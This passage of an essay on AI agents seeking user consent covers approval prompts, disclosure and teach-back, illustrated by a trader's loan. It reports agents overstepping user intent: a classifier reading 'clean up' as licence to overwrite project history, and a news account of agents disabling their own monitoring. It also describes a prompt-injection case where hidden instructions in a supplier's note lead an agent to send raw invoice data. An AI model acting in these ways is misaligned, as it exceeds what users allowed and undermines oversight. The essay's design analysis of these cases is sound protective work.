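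Standing permissions also fail differently among programmers than in Yan's experiment. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Yan's participants wrote their rules before they saw any prompts, and mostly chose to be asked. Programmers who write rules after weeks of prompts may mainly want the prompts to stop.

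### Letting a model choose

A model reviewer does not tire as it checks more actions, but it is weak at judging what the user has agreed to.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a review, in which a separate model, called a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve the action. In a quick first pass, the classifier errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. It then reconsiders whatever it stopped, reasoning step by step, which reduces that figure to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative, and after three blocks in a row the agent must ask the user.

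Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the error is a familiar one in which the user agrees to an action under one description and the agent carries it out under another.

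Agents also misjudge their own authority. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The model that decides whether to ask the user should therefore be separate from the agent proposing the action.

A model could instead predict what the user would have said. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations. Their system predicted these choices with 85.1% accuracy by combining a person's earlier answers with those of similar people, and with 66.9% accuracy when it had no earlier answers from that person.

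Predicting the user's answers saves her trouble, but the predictions reproduce her mistakes as well as her preferences. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little. If the trader had approved three English contracts because she could not read them, a system trained on her answers would approve the fourth without asking her. Predictions are safer for matters she understands, such as which of her suppliers may have her phone number. For contracts, the reviewing model should compare the terms with what she said she wanted.

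### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A prompt protects the user only if she would not want the action and she realizes this when the agent asks. The benefit is then the loss she avoids. This gives a rule of thumb for an agent that already has permission for the general task and is deciding whether to check a particular step. It should ask when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the user does not want the action,
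- *L* is what she would lose if it went ahead,
- *d* is the chance that she would catch the problem and say no,
- *c* is the cost of interrupting her.

Suppose each interruption costs the trader 50 cents, mostly because she loses track of a conversation with a customer. The other numbers in this table are also invented. The 60 dollars is what three renewals would add to her debt.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *d* | Benefit of asking |
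|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an advertisement to the trash | 1% | 1 dollar | 90% | 1 cent |
| Send an order to her supplier in Hausa | 10% | 20 dollars | 80% | 1.60 dollars |
| Accept the English loan contract, if the prompt gives only the sum and the lender | 20% | 60 dollars | 2% | 24 cents |
| Accept the same contract, if the prompt also explains the renewals in Hausa | 20% | 60 dollars | 60% | 7.20 dollars |

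The agent should move the advertisement without asking and check the order before sending it. The two prompts about the loan concern the same contract and the same possible loss. They differ only in her chance of catching the problem, which makes one prompt worth thirty times as much as the other.

The chance that a user will catch a bad action varies widely, even among people who can read what they approve. Yan's participants caught about 60% of the overreach when they had to approve every action, and Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of the dangerous commands. For a user who does not know the language or the subject, the chance can be close to zero, in which case a prompt has very little value even if the possible loss is large.

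More prompts do not solve this. Suppose the agent split the English contract into ten clauses and asked the trader about each one. At best, each prompt would give her an independent 2% chance of noticing the problem, or about 18% in total. The ten prompts would then save her 2.20 dollars on average and cost her 5 dollars in interruptions. The real result would be worse, because she lacks the same knowledge each time. If she misses the problem at the first clause, she will probably miss it at the tenth. The extra prompts would also tire her and make her more likely to miss problems she could have caught.

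A low *d* does not make it safe to sign without asking. The trader's expected loss on this contract is 12 dollars (20% of 60 dollars) without a prompt, 11.76 dollars with the uninformative prompt, and 4.80 dollars with the Hausa explanation. Whatever the formula's result, a request to find a loan is not permission to accept one. When the trader cannot judge the offer, the agent has to explain it better, bring in someone who can check it, or leave it unsigned.

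The formula also leaves out the risk that a user denies a wanted action by mistake. When Yan's participants had to approve every action by hand, about 6% of the required actions did not go ahead. If an action is almost certainly wanted, a prompt may therefore do more harm than good, even if the interruption itself is harmless.

### Spending fewer questions, at better moments

Agents usually ask more than they need to. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited agents to one to three questions per task in simulated customer service. The burden on users fell by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of the score they had with no limit. Each question added one point to the burden measure, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. A question was worth asking only if the task needed the answer, the agent could not find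 it elsewhere, and the user could supply it.

The requirement that the user can supply the answer plays the same role as *d* in the formula. An agent should ask the trader how much stock she wants to buy, because only she knows, but not whether an arbitration clause is acceptable, because she has no way to tell.

The limit did not apply to confirmations that the task's rules required, and the users were language models, which never got tired or annoyed. The results therefore support cutting clarifying questions, but they do not show that an agent can safely skip asking before it pays or signs.

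The drawbacks of a prompt also depend on its timing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the disruption of interrupting a person, the time she takes to answer, and the harm of leaving the task unfinished while the agent waits. In Yan's experiment, people who had written rules took about nine seconds to answer each prompt, so the interruption may well be a greater burden than answering. If the trader's loan offer is open until tomorrow, the agent can wait until she has closed her stall. If it expires in ten minutes, waiting could lose her the offer, but a deadline that short is itself a reason for suspicion.

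An agent can also ask too early. At the start of the task, it could ask the trader to approve a plan to find a lender and borrow 200 dollars, but neither of them would yet know the fee. One advantage of asking early is that people seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach, so the difference does not prove that they check plans more carefully for danger. Even so, rejecting a plan changes the agent's course before it has acted.

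If a user cannot undo an action, the agent needs to ask again once it knows the details. One student in Pochampally and colleagues' study had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have let them review the text first. For the loan, the agent might check the amount and purpose when the trader makes her request, then not contact her again until it has a firm offer.

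## Explaining the action so that the user can decide

Once the agent has a firm offer, it has to explain the offer to the trader. The contract runs to several pages of English, and she is on the phone at her stall, so the agent has perhaps half a minute of her attention. The agent's designer therefore has to know which facts she must understand before her yes counts as permission. Philosophers of medicine have argued about this for decades, and their answers would lead to different agent designs.

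### What the user has to understand

Beauchamp and Faden ask the most of the person consenting, who must substantially understand the material facts. Because the source of that understanding doesn't matter to them, a heart surgeon who needs a heart operation can authorize it without any explanation, but a patient who hears a perfect explanation and doesn't understand it has not authorized the operation. An agent built on this view would have to keep explaining the loan until the trader understood it, and leave the contract unsigned if she never did. Similarly, Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, as well as for disclosing them.

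Many patients would fail such a test. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of studies from 1961 to 2006 in which half of the participants understood the risks and only 44% understood that they could withdraw. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer and another 40% were unsure. If consent requires understanding all the material facts, a large share of medical research has gone ahead without consent.

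Millum and Bromwich think that most of those consents may have been valid. Suppose an experimental drug carries a risk that nobody has discovered. The researcher describes the risks she knows and adds that there may be others, and a volunteer understands her and agrees. His consent seems valid. Now suppose she knows about the extra risk but tells him only what she told him before. His consent no longer seems valid, even though he understands just as much. Millum and Bromwich therefore attribute the difference to her conduct. By withholding a fact that she had reason to think would matter to him, she took control of his decision.

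On this view, the researcher must disclose a great deal, but the volunteer has to understand only three things: that the researcher is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. If a patient mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic and says yes, he has not consented to the blood draw. But a patient who knows that a needle will go into his arm can consent to it without understanding the risks.

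Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, replies that this requires too little, because consent can be invalid when the person was in too poor a position to decide, even if the other side gave her all the help it could. Users who cannot check what they sign are often in that position. An agent might explain a pension transfer as well as anyone could, and the user might still be guessing.

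Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who is about to join a trial that will implant a device in his brain but stares out of the window while the doctor explains it. He may understand enough to give valid consent, but they agree that enrolling him could still be wrong, because researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well. That duty grows with what the person stands to lose, and it may require testing whether they have understood.

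The disagreement also matters less for a contract than for an operation. An operation is one thing and its risks are another, so a patient can agree to the operation without knowing the risks. But a loan contract is made of obligations. Millum and Bromwich hold that a person must grasp how her consent changes what others are permitted to do, and the trader's yes would let the lender collect up to 280 dollars from her. The renewals are therefore part of what she is agreeing to. Neither pair of philosophers discusses loans, but their views would probably sort the facts like this:

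| Fact | Beauchamp and Faden | Millum and Bromwich |
|---|---|---|
| Her yes lets the agent sign | She must understand it | She must understand it |
| She will owe 220 dollars, or up to 280 if the loan renews | She must understand it | She must understand it |
| A cooperative nearby lends for less | She must understand it | The agent must tell her |
| The lender pays the agent's developer a commission | She must understand it | The agent must tell her |
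| The lender's corporate history | Not needed | Not needed |

Suppose the agent mentions the cooperative just as a customer interrupts, and the trader doesn't take it in. On the minimal view, her yes is still valid. But repeating it takes five seconds and could save her at least 10 dollars, so a good agent would do so whichever theory is right.

### Consent as giving up a protection

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as a way to set aside obligations that people normally have towards one another. For example, a patient who agrees to surgery sets aside the obligation not to cut them open, but only for one surgeon and one operation. How much care the consent needs depends on what the patient is setting aside. Heart surgery therefore calls for a different standard from taking a pulse, and it is a mistake to use a single strict procedure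 for everything, as Lerner (2008) explains in the review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill*.

For each action, an agent's designer can therefore ask which protection the user would lose by saying yes. A user who approves a calendar entry loses almost none. By approving the loan, the trader would give a stranger a claim on her earnings. If the lender's app also copied her phone's address book, she would give up some of her customers' privacy as well as her own, which an explanation that covered only the money would leave out.

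Manson and O'Neill also object to thinking of information as something a doctor pours into a patient. Listeners draw their own conclusions from what they hear, and may doubt or misunderstand it. An agent can therefore give an accurate summary and still leave the user with a false belief.

It is less clear how much understanding their theory requires. Dougherty reads them as requiring the patient to grasp the risks and alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the same book an argument that patients need only ready access to the facts in case they suspect abuse. Lerner complains that the book has almost no case studies, which would have helped to settle such questions. The weaker reading would do little to protect the trader, because she could have had access to the English contract all along and would have had no reason to suspect anything until the second fee arrived.

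### What the agent has to tell her

Millum and Bromwich give the most usable rule for disclosure. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

An agent that has read the whole contract knows every clause, so ignorance will rarely excuse its silence. If it skimmed the contract and missed the renewals, the trader ends up with the same debt as if it had knowingly kept quiet, but Millum and Bromwich would not call its silence fraudulent. They would treat it like a researcher who doesn't know a published risk of her own drug because she hasn't kept up with her field. She has failed in a different duty, which is to be competent.

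Telling someone a fact in a form she can't follow doesn't count as informing her. Millum and Bromwich say that if a researcher explains a study in English to a volunteer she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns as much as if she had said nothing. They take the same view of jargon. They add that researchers now know which ways of explaining things usually fail, so a researcher who keeps using them when better ones are available risks invalidating the consent. Many approval prompts are open to this criticism, especially those that link to a page of terms. Millum and Bromwich point out that hospital consent forms often look like online terms and conditions, which people have learned to accept without reading, so patients infer that nobody expects them to read the forms.

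A true statement can also mislead by what it leaves out. After a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine, up to a third of patients get a headache. If the doctor lists other risks but not this one, patients will assume that it isn't common. In the same way, "200 dollars for a fee of 20" is true on the first day of the loan, but it implies that there is only one fee.

Consent covers an action only as the person understood it, so the agent also cannot argue that agreeing to the loan meant agreeing to the renewals. O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* describes a real case at Alder Hey, a British hospital, where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later learned that the hospital had taken organs. Organs are made of tissue, but the parents said they had never agreed to the removal of organs, and O'Neill thinks they were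 logically right.

The agent cannot solve this by reading the user the entire contract. O'Neill suggests giving people a limited amount of accurate information, easy ways to get more, and easy ways to withdraw their consent. Someone who can ask for more at any time, and gets honest answers, can check for herself that nobody is deceiving her. Withdrawing consent helps only if the action can be reversed, and O'Neill gives the removal of an appendix as an example of one that can't.

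Layers of detail suit a voice agent very well. A leaflet offers everyone the same second page, but an agent can answer a user's own questions, in her language, as often as she likes. However, she has to know there is something to ask. The short first explanation should therefore give material facts she would not think to ask about priority over those she would probably ask about unprompted, such as the lender's name or the size of the fee.

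One such fact is that she is dealing with software. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where a program reads the chest X-ray and may classify the patient before any clinician has looked at the image. According to the paper, patients are not told that software made the judgement, how often it errs, or how to ask for a human opinion. In Ghana, phone companies and health platforms offer symptom checkers that callers may not recognize as AI. Brown and Yamoah rely on published accounts of these systems and say that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand them. If the trader thinks a bank clerk is speaking, she may assume that a person has looked at her case and thinks she can afford the loan.

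### Which kinds of explanation work

Researchers have tested ways of explaining things much more thoroughly in medicine than in software. Nishimura and colleagues collected randomized trials of 54 changes to the consent process, published up to September 2010. Most of the trials were in medical research. After the consent process, participants answered questions about what they had agreed to or, if the study was hypothetical, what they would have been agreeing to.

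The table leaves out seven changes of mixed kinds. The pooled effect is in standard deviations, so 0.53 means that the average person who had a longer discussion scored higher than about 70% of the comparison group. The last column gives the median result among the trials for which the review lists scores.

| Change | Number tested | Share with a significant gain | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Median change in score |
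|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 16 | 31% | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 4 points |
| Rewritten form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 3 points |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 50% | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 10.5 points |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 33% | Not pooled | 11 points |

Nishimura and colleagues conclude that rewritten forms and longer discussions work best, but the evidence for discussions is more convincing. A pooled effect of 1.73 would put the average reader of a rewritten form above 96% of the people who read the original, which is hard to reconcile with a median gain of 3 points. The pooled figure includes only some of the trials, and a few large successes may have inflated it. In most trials the simpler form barely helped. One team rewrote a form for 317 healthy volunteers at a US sixth-grade reading level (about age eleven), and scores went from 77% to 79%.

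Some rewriting worked. In a 1969 trial with 44 hospital employees, a shorter form raised scores from 45% to 67%. Among 146 volunteers, a booklet in simpler language raised scores from 64% to 85%. But elderly volunteers scored slightly lower with larger type.

The discussions are the closest thing in the review to what an agent does. In the largest of those trials, 230 cancer patients went through the usual process, and some also had a telephone conversation with an oncology nurse. The patients who had the call scored 83%, and the others 66%. A trial in Vellore, India, compared individual counselling with a group discussion for the parents of malnourished children, and both groups scored 73%. Both groups had a conversation, so the trial is weak evidence on whether talking works better than reading.

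A conversation probably helps because the person can ask about whatever she missed. If so, AI agents have an advantage, since they can offer every user a long, patient conversation at very little cost. In one early attempt included in the review, a computerized character explained a consent form to healthy volunteers in 2009. They scored 42%, compared with 39% for those without it. With only 18 people, the trial was too small to show whether the character helped, and the program was far more limited than a current language model.

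The agent should answer the trader's questions from the contract itself, and tell her when the contract doesn't settle the point. A language model may give a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, and the trader can't tell them apart, whereas a nurse who explains a trial usually knows it well and will say when she doesn't know something. If the trader asks whether she can repay early without a penalty and no clause covers it, the agent should say so rather than reassure her that most lenders allow it.

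The size of all these gains is uncertain, partly because the trials used different questions. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of understanding. Scores will be higher in a trial where people have to recognize a risk in a list than in one where they have to describe it. The quizzes in the table both measure understanding and improve it, as teach-back is meant to do.

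### Speech, pictures and translation

Reading a document aloud to a user who reads little is not enough to make it clear. In one trial in the review, parents scored 50% with a narrated video that required no reading, against 47% with the ordinary form. They scored 51% with a computer presentation that had pictures and narration, and 53% with a simpler paper form that had added pictures. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, some of those parents could presumably read the form. Speech should help much more when someone can't read the form at all, because the alternative is no explanation.

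When an agent explains an action aloud, the listener has to remember each number while hearing the next and can't look back as a reader can. The agent should use few figures and say the important ones first. If the phone has a screen, the agent could also show four piles of coins, each larger than the last, from 220 to 280 dollars, so that the trader can keep looking at the amounts while it talks.

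Translation creates a less visible problem. When the agent explains an English contract in Hausa, it interprets, shortens and translates the contract all at once, and the trader can't check any of these steps. Suppose the contract says that the loan "may renew up to three times". This can mean that the lender is entitled to renew it or that the borrower is allowed to ask. If the agent picks the second reading, the Hausa sentence will be grammatical and the trader will believe that the choice is hers.

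A careful design would separate the steps. The agent could first extract the important terms in a fixed form: the amount, the date, who can trigger each change, and what happens if nobody acts. A second model, which hasn't seen the original, could translate the Hausa explanation back into English and compare it with that list. This would catch a translation in which 280 became 208, or in which "unless" disappeared. Another model or a person has to check the list against the contract, because the explanation and the comparison both depend on the list and would not reveal a mistake in it. The agent should also keep the original wording of each clause next to its explanation, so that anyone who helps the trader later can see where an error came in.

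Some laws put this burden on the business. Section 1632 of California's Civil Code covers many consumer contracts that a business negotiates mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. The business must give the customer a translation before she signs, and if it doesn't, she can cancel. The law makes an exception for a customer who negotiates through her own interpreter. Its definition of an interpreter describes a human adult, so it is unclear whether a customer who used an AI agent would lose her right to the translation, which would be a poor result. Such a law would do little for the trader anyway, because Hausa isn't on the list and she would struggle to read the translation.

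### Stating the combined consequence

An approval prompt usually describes only the next step, which sometimes looks harmless because the problem lies in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the tool is allowed, and the file has a harmless-looking name. The prompt doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's "summary totals only" rule.

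The trader's loan has the same structure. Each renewal adds only 20 dollars, and no single clause mentions 280.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases. It repeats the user's restriction in the user's own words at the top, then shows where the file came from and exactly what the agent is about to send, to whom and with which tool. A statement just above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving would transfer it to the auditor. The user has to notice that this would break the restriction, because the prompt does not point it out. The prompt highlights the earlier steps that support the statement, and the user can open them to check.

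The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompts. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them on requests that broke the user's rules.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
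| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 points from the top row to the bottom, and 22.5 of those came from giving people more information. The other 8.3 points separate the last two rows, where the volunteers saw the same facts arranged differently. That gain may not be real. After statistical adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people used each prompt, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. The organized prompt does seem to have saved people about five seconds per decision compared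 with the log.

The combined statement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the organized prompt. One sentence may be too short to describe such a chain. The study also used only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could lead people to approve requests they would otherwise have questioned, and they want to test that next.

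With the better prompts, people were also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would matter a good deal in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people answer at the rates in the table. With the short prompt, they would approve between 5 and 6 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 83 harmless ones. With the organized prompt, they would approve between 2 and 3 unsafe requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. They would stop about three more unsafe actions but mistakenly refuse about 58 more harmless ones, and each decision would take twice as long. The added refusals and time are justified for signing loans but not for moving files, so agents should reserve full explanations for the few actions that could do serious harm.

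These volunteers could read and were looking at a screen. The trader could not check the agent's statement by opening a log in English, so she would have to trust it or ask somebody else to look. But the main finding should apply even more strongly to her, because in her first prompt she heard only "200 dollars for a fee of 20" and could not work out the rest from that.

### The trader's loan, said aloud

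In English, the agent's explanation could go like this:

> You would pay back 220 dollars in 30 days. If you haven't paid by then, the loan renews by itself for another 30 days and adds 20 dollars. It can renew three times, so you could owe up to 280 dollars. I have not signed yet. If you say "borrow", I will sign and you will owe this money. If you say no, you owe nothing. You can ask me anything first, or tell me to look for another lender.

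It has 76 words and takes about half a minute to say. The first sentence contains the two totals and the reason they differ, so she hears the most important facts even if a customer interrupts after ten seconds. The agent does the addition for her because sums are hard to do while listening.

The middle of the explanation covers the other things that Millum and Bromwich say she must understand: that the agent is asking for her permission, what her answer will do, and how to refuse. The agent asks her to say "borrow" because a spoken "yes" can be ambiguous. In a real call, it should replace "30 days" with a date or with something she already counts by, such as the fourth market day from now.

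The explanation leaves out the lender's name and address, which she can ask for. It assumes that the agent has already told her that it is software, that it knows of no cheaper offer, and that nobody is paying its developer a commission. Before she answered, the agent would have to tell her if any of these were untrue, and what the contract allows the lender to do after day 120, even if the explanation then took more than half a minute. If the lender could take her stock, the agent should say so near the beginning, along with the 280 dollars.

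## Checking that the user has understood

The agent has told the trader over the phone that she could owe up to 280 dollars. It can't tell from her "yes, fine" whether she followed every word or was counting change while it explained the renewals.

### How much people understand after an ordinary explanation

The best evidence on how often explanations fail comes from medicine, where researchers have been asking clinical trial participants what they understood about the trials they agreed to join since at least 1980. Tam and colleagues pooled 103 of these studies in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*. About a quarter of participants missed even the points that people understood best.

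| What the participant had to know | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The trial had risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and found that the share of participants who understood the role of chance ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural participants knew that taking part was voluntary. We cannot use such figures to estimate how many traders would understand a loan.

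Participants understood no more in recent trials than in trials 30 years earlier. Tam and colleagues suggest four possible reasons: people may already understand as much as they can, trials have become more complicated, researchers have not tried hard enough to improve understanding, or the analysis lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. The first reason is the least convincing, because in other studies nearly everyone could give the right answers once someone had corrected their mistakes.

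One of the worst results comes from western Ethiopia, where Tiruneh, Yilma and colleagues (2024) questioned 338 parents whose children had taken part in malnutrition surveys (*Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*). Only 26.3% knew that the survey was research, while 53.6% thought it was part of the health service. More than half thought they needed permission to withdraw. Yet 65% said that somebody had told them the survey's purpose, so at least 39% said they had been told the purpose but did not know that the survey was research. Perhaps the staff told parents that the children would be weighed but not that this was for a study.

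All these percentages depend on how the researchers tested understanding. Some used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which people can answer by recognizing the right option or guessing. Others asked people to explain in their own words, and those participants were less likely to show that they understood the trial's purpose or their right to leave it. The Ethiopian survey used closed questions, so the parents may have understood even less than the survey found.

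The timing of the questions also matters. Some researchers asked within an hour of the explanation and others up to five years later, and the later they asked, the fewer participants could name a risk. A patient who names no risk after a year may have forgotten it or may never have understood it. A consent toolkit from Temple Health cites interviews with 55 men after prostate surgery, 18% of whom could not recall a major sexual side effect that the consent process had emphasized. Forgetting the risk after signing would not affect the men's consent, but never having understood it would have weakened that consent from the start. Interviews after surgery cannot show which happened, but an agent can find out whether a user understands a risk by asking while the offer is still open.

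### Why "Do you understand?" fails

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 51.4% of rheumatology patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed a high level of knowledge when tested. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study from Romania, reports a similar gap.

Someone who has misunderstood usually has no reason to suspect it. *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* quotes a doctor who told a man with diabetes to add a second drug to the one he was taking. Three months later the man reported no trouble with the new drug, but he had stopped taking the old one because he thought the new one replaced it. If the doctor had asked whether he had any questions, he would truthfully have said no. Other patients have questions but don't ask them. In a Canadian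 study, 10% of participants admitted they had been afraid to ask.

Most professionals still rely on this kind of check. According to *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirm a participant's understanding, but most did so by asking whether the participant had any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83% of them. Coleman (2026) argues in *Does that make sense?* that relying on patients' own reports of understanding makes care less safe. An agent that ends its explanation with "Does that make sense?" has the same problem, since its log will show only that users said yes.

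### Teach-back

In teach-back, a nurse asks the patient to say in his own words what he has just heard, rather than asking whether he understood it. The nurse explains again whatever he got wrong, then checks again. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) includes this second check in its definition of the method, because a patient who nods at a correction may have misunderstood it too.

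In a stricter version, which researchers call teach-to-goal, staff ask a fixed set of questions and repeat the explanation until the person answers them all correctly. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (Sudore and colleagues, 2006) reports using it with 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. Staff read out a consent form written at a US sixth-grade level, asked seven questions, and explained again whatever the person had missed. *"Teach-to-Goal" to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar process with 129 older people in jail, who had up to three attempts at nine questions.

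| Everything correct by | Older patients, seven questions | Older jail inmates, nine questions |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 28% | 46% |
| Second attempt | 80% | 90% |
| End of the process | 98% | 97% |

The four inmates who failed all three attempts had been ready to sign.

A first-attempt pass rate of 28% is consistent with fairly good understanding. Someone with an independent five-in-six chance of getting each question right will get all seven right only 28% of the time. On a three-question test, she would get every question right 58% of the time. A long test therefore fails many people who understand most of what they heard, so an agent should ask only about the few facts that matter.

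In Sudore's study, people with lower literacy and black participants needed more rounds of explanation, even after statistical adjustment. People whose first language was not English also needed more, but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment. Nearly everyone eventually understood, which is encouraging for users like the trader. Literacy seems to have affected how many explanations people needed much more than whether they could understand.

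However, neither study had a comparison group, and both tested people on points that staff had just corrected. Some of those who passed may have remembered the right answer only briefly.

### Trials with a comparison group

The gains look much smaller in randomized trials. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink et al., 2010) reports a trial of 575 patients awaiting surgery at seven US veterans' hospitals. Half of them had to repeat the key points before they could sign. On a separate questionnaire, these patients scored 71.4% on average and the others 68.2%, a statistically significant difference of only about 3 points. Even patients who had repeated the key points to their surgeon's satisfaction got more than a quarter of the questionnaire wrong on average.

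Talevski and colleagues count teach-back as effective in 19 of the 20 studies in their review, which is generous. Only nine of the studies were randomized trials. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony, Weir and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the nine, at an Australian telephone helpline for parents. The review lists two improvements from that trial, neither statistically significant, and does not mention that teach-back had no effect on the trial's main outcome. Callers were no more likely to say that they had enough information after the nurses had learned teach-back. Callers with low health literacy may have benefited. Their odds of feeling confident to act were 2.4 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 5.98, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large.

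The benefits of teach-back can also fade. In one study from the same review, adding it to a lesson for people with diabetes improved what they remembered immediately afterwards but not two weeks later.

The newest evidence on teach-back is mixed. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. The most reliable benefit was that parents measured their children's medicine more accurately. But in those trials the parents usually also got pictures, plain-language instructions or a dosing syringe, so it is unclear how much teach-back contributed. One trial isolated its effect by giving 85 caregivers the same visual lesson on toothpaste with or without teach-back, and found no significant difference in how much toothpaste they used. The review also cites a 2026 meta-analysis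 of adult patients that found no consistent effect on knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, by contrast, reports that knowledge was among the outcomes that improved most consistently.

These trials mostly tested whether teach-back helps people learn, and it seems to help somewhat in some cases. An agent also needs teach-back to find out whether it may sign. Even if answering questions taught the trader nothing, a wrong answer would show that she had not agreed to the loan as it really is.

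### Literacy and the capacity to decide

A few users will keep giving wrong answers however well the agent explains. Some may lack the capacity to decide, which is different from being unable to read. A trader who cannot read a loan contract may still weigh prices and debts every day. A retired judge with dementia may read the contract aloud perfectly and be unable to say a minute later what it would cost him.

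The best-known test of capacity is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, an interview that takes about twenty minutes. The interviewer explains the decision the person faces, asks questions about it, and scores four abilities.

- **Understanding** is the ability to restate the facts, for instance that the lender adds 20 dollars every 30 days.
- **Appreciation** means seeing that the facts apply to oneself. A borrower who agrees that late loans renew but is certain that the lender would never charge *her* may lack it.
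- **Reasoning** is comparing the options and their consequences. A trader who says she would sooner borrow now than miss the holiday trade is reasoning, whether or not she is right about the holiday.
- **Expressing a choice** requires a clear answer that stays the same long enough to act on.

The tool has no fixed pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge whether the scores are good enough for the decision. A much shorter questionnaire, the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC), has ten questions worth up to two points each and takes about five minutes. Researchers use it for screening, so a low score is a reason to explain again or arrange a fuller assessment. It does not by itself show that the person cannot decide.

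Teach-back covers mainly the first of the four abilities. A user could pass it and still believe that the renewals will never happen to her. Failing it is also weak evidence of incapacity, since the line may be bad, the translation clumsy or the user exhausted. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* includes a study of older cancer patients whose capacity and energy fluctuated, so the same person may do better at another time. Ahalt and colleagues also warn that researchers may easily miss early dementia in a carefully scripted conversation, and an approval prompt is more tightly scripted than most conversations.

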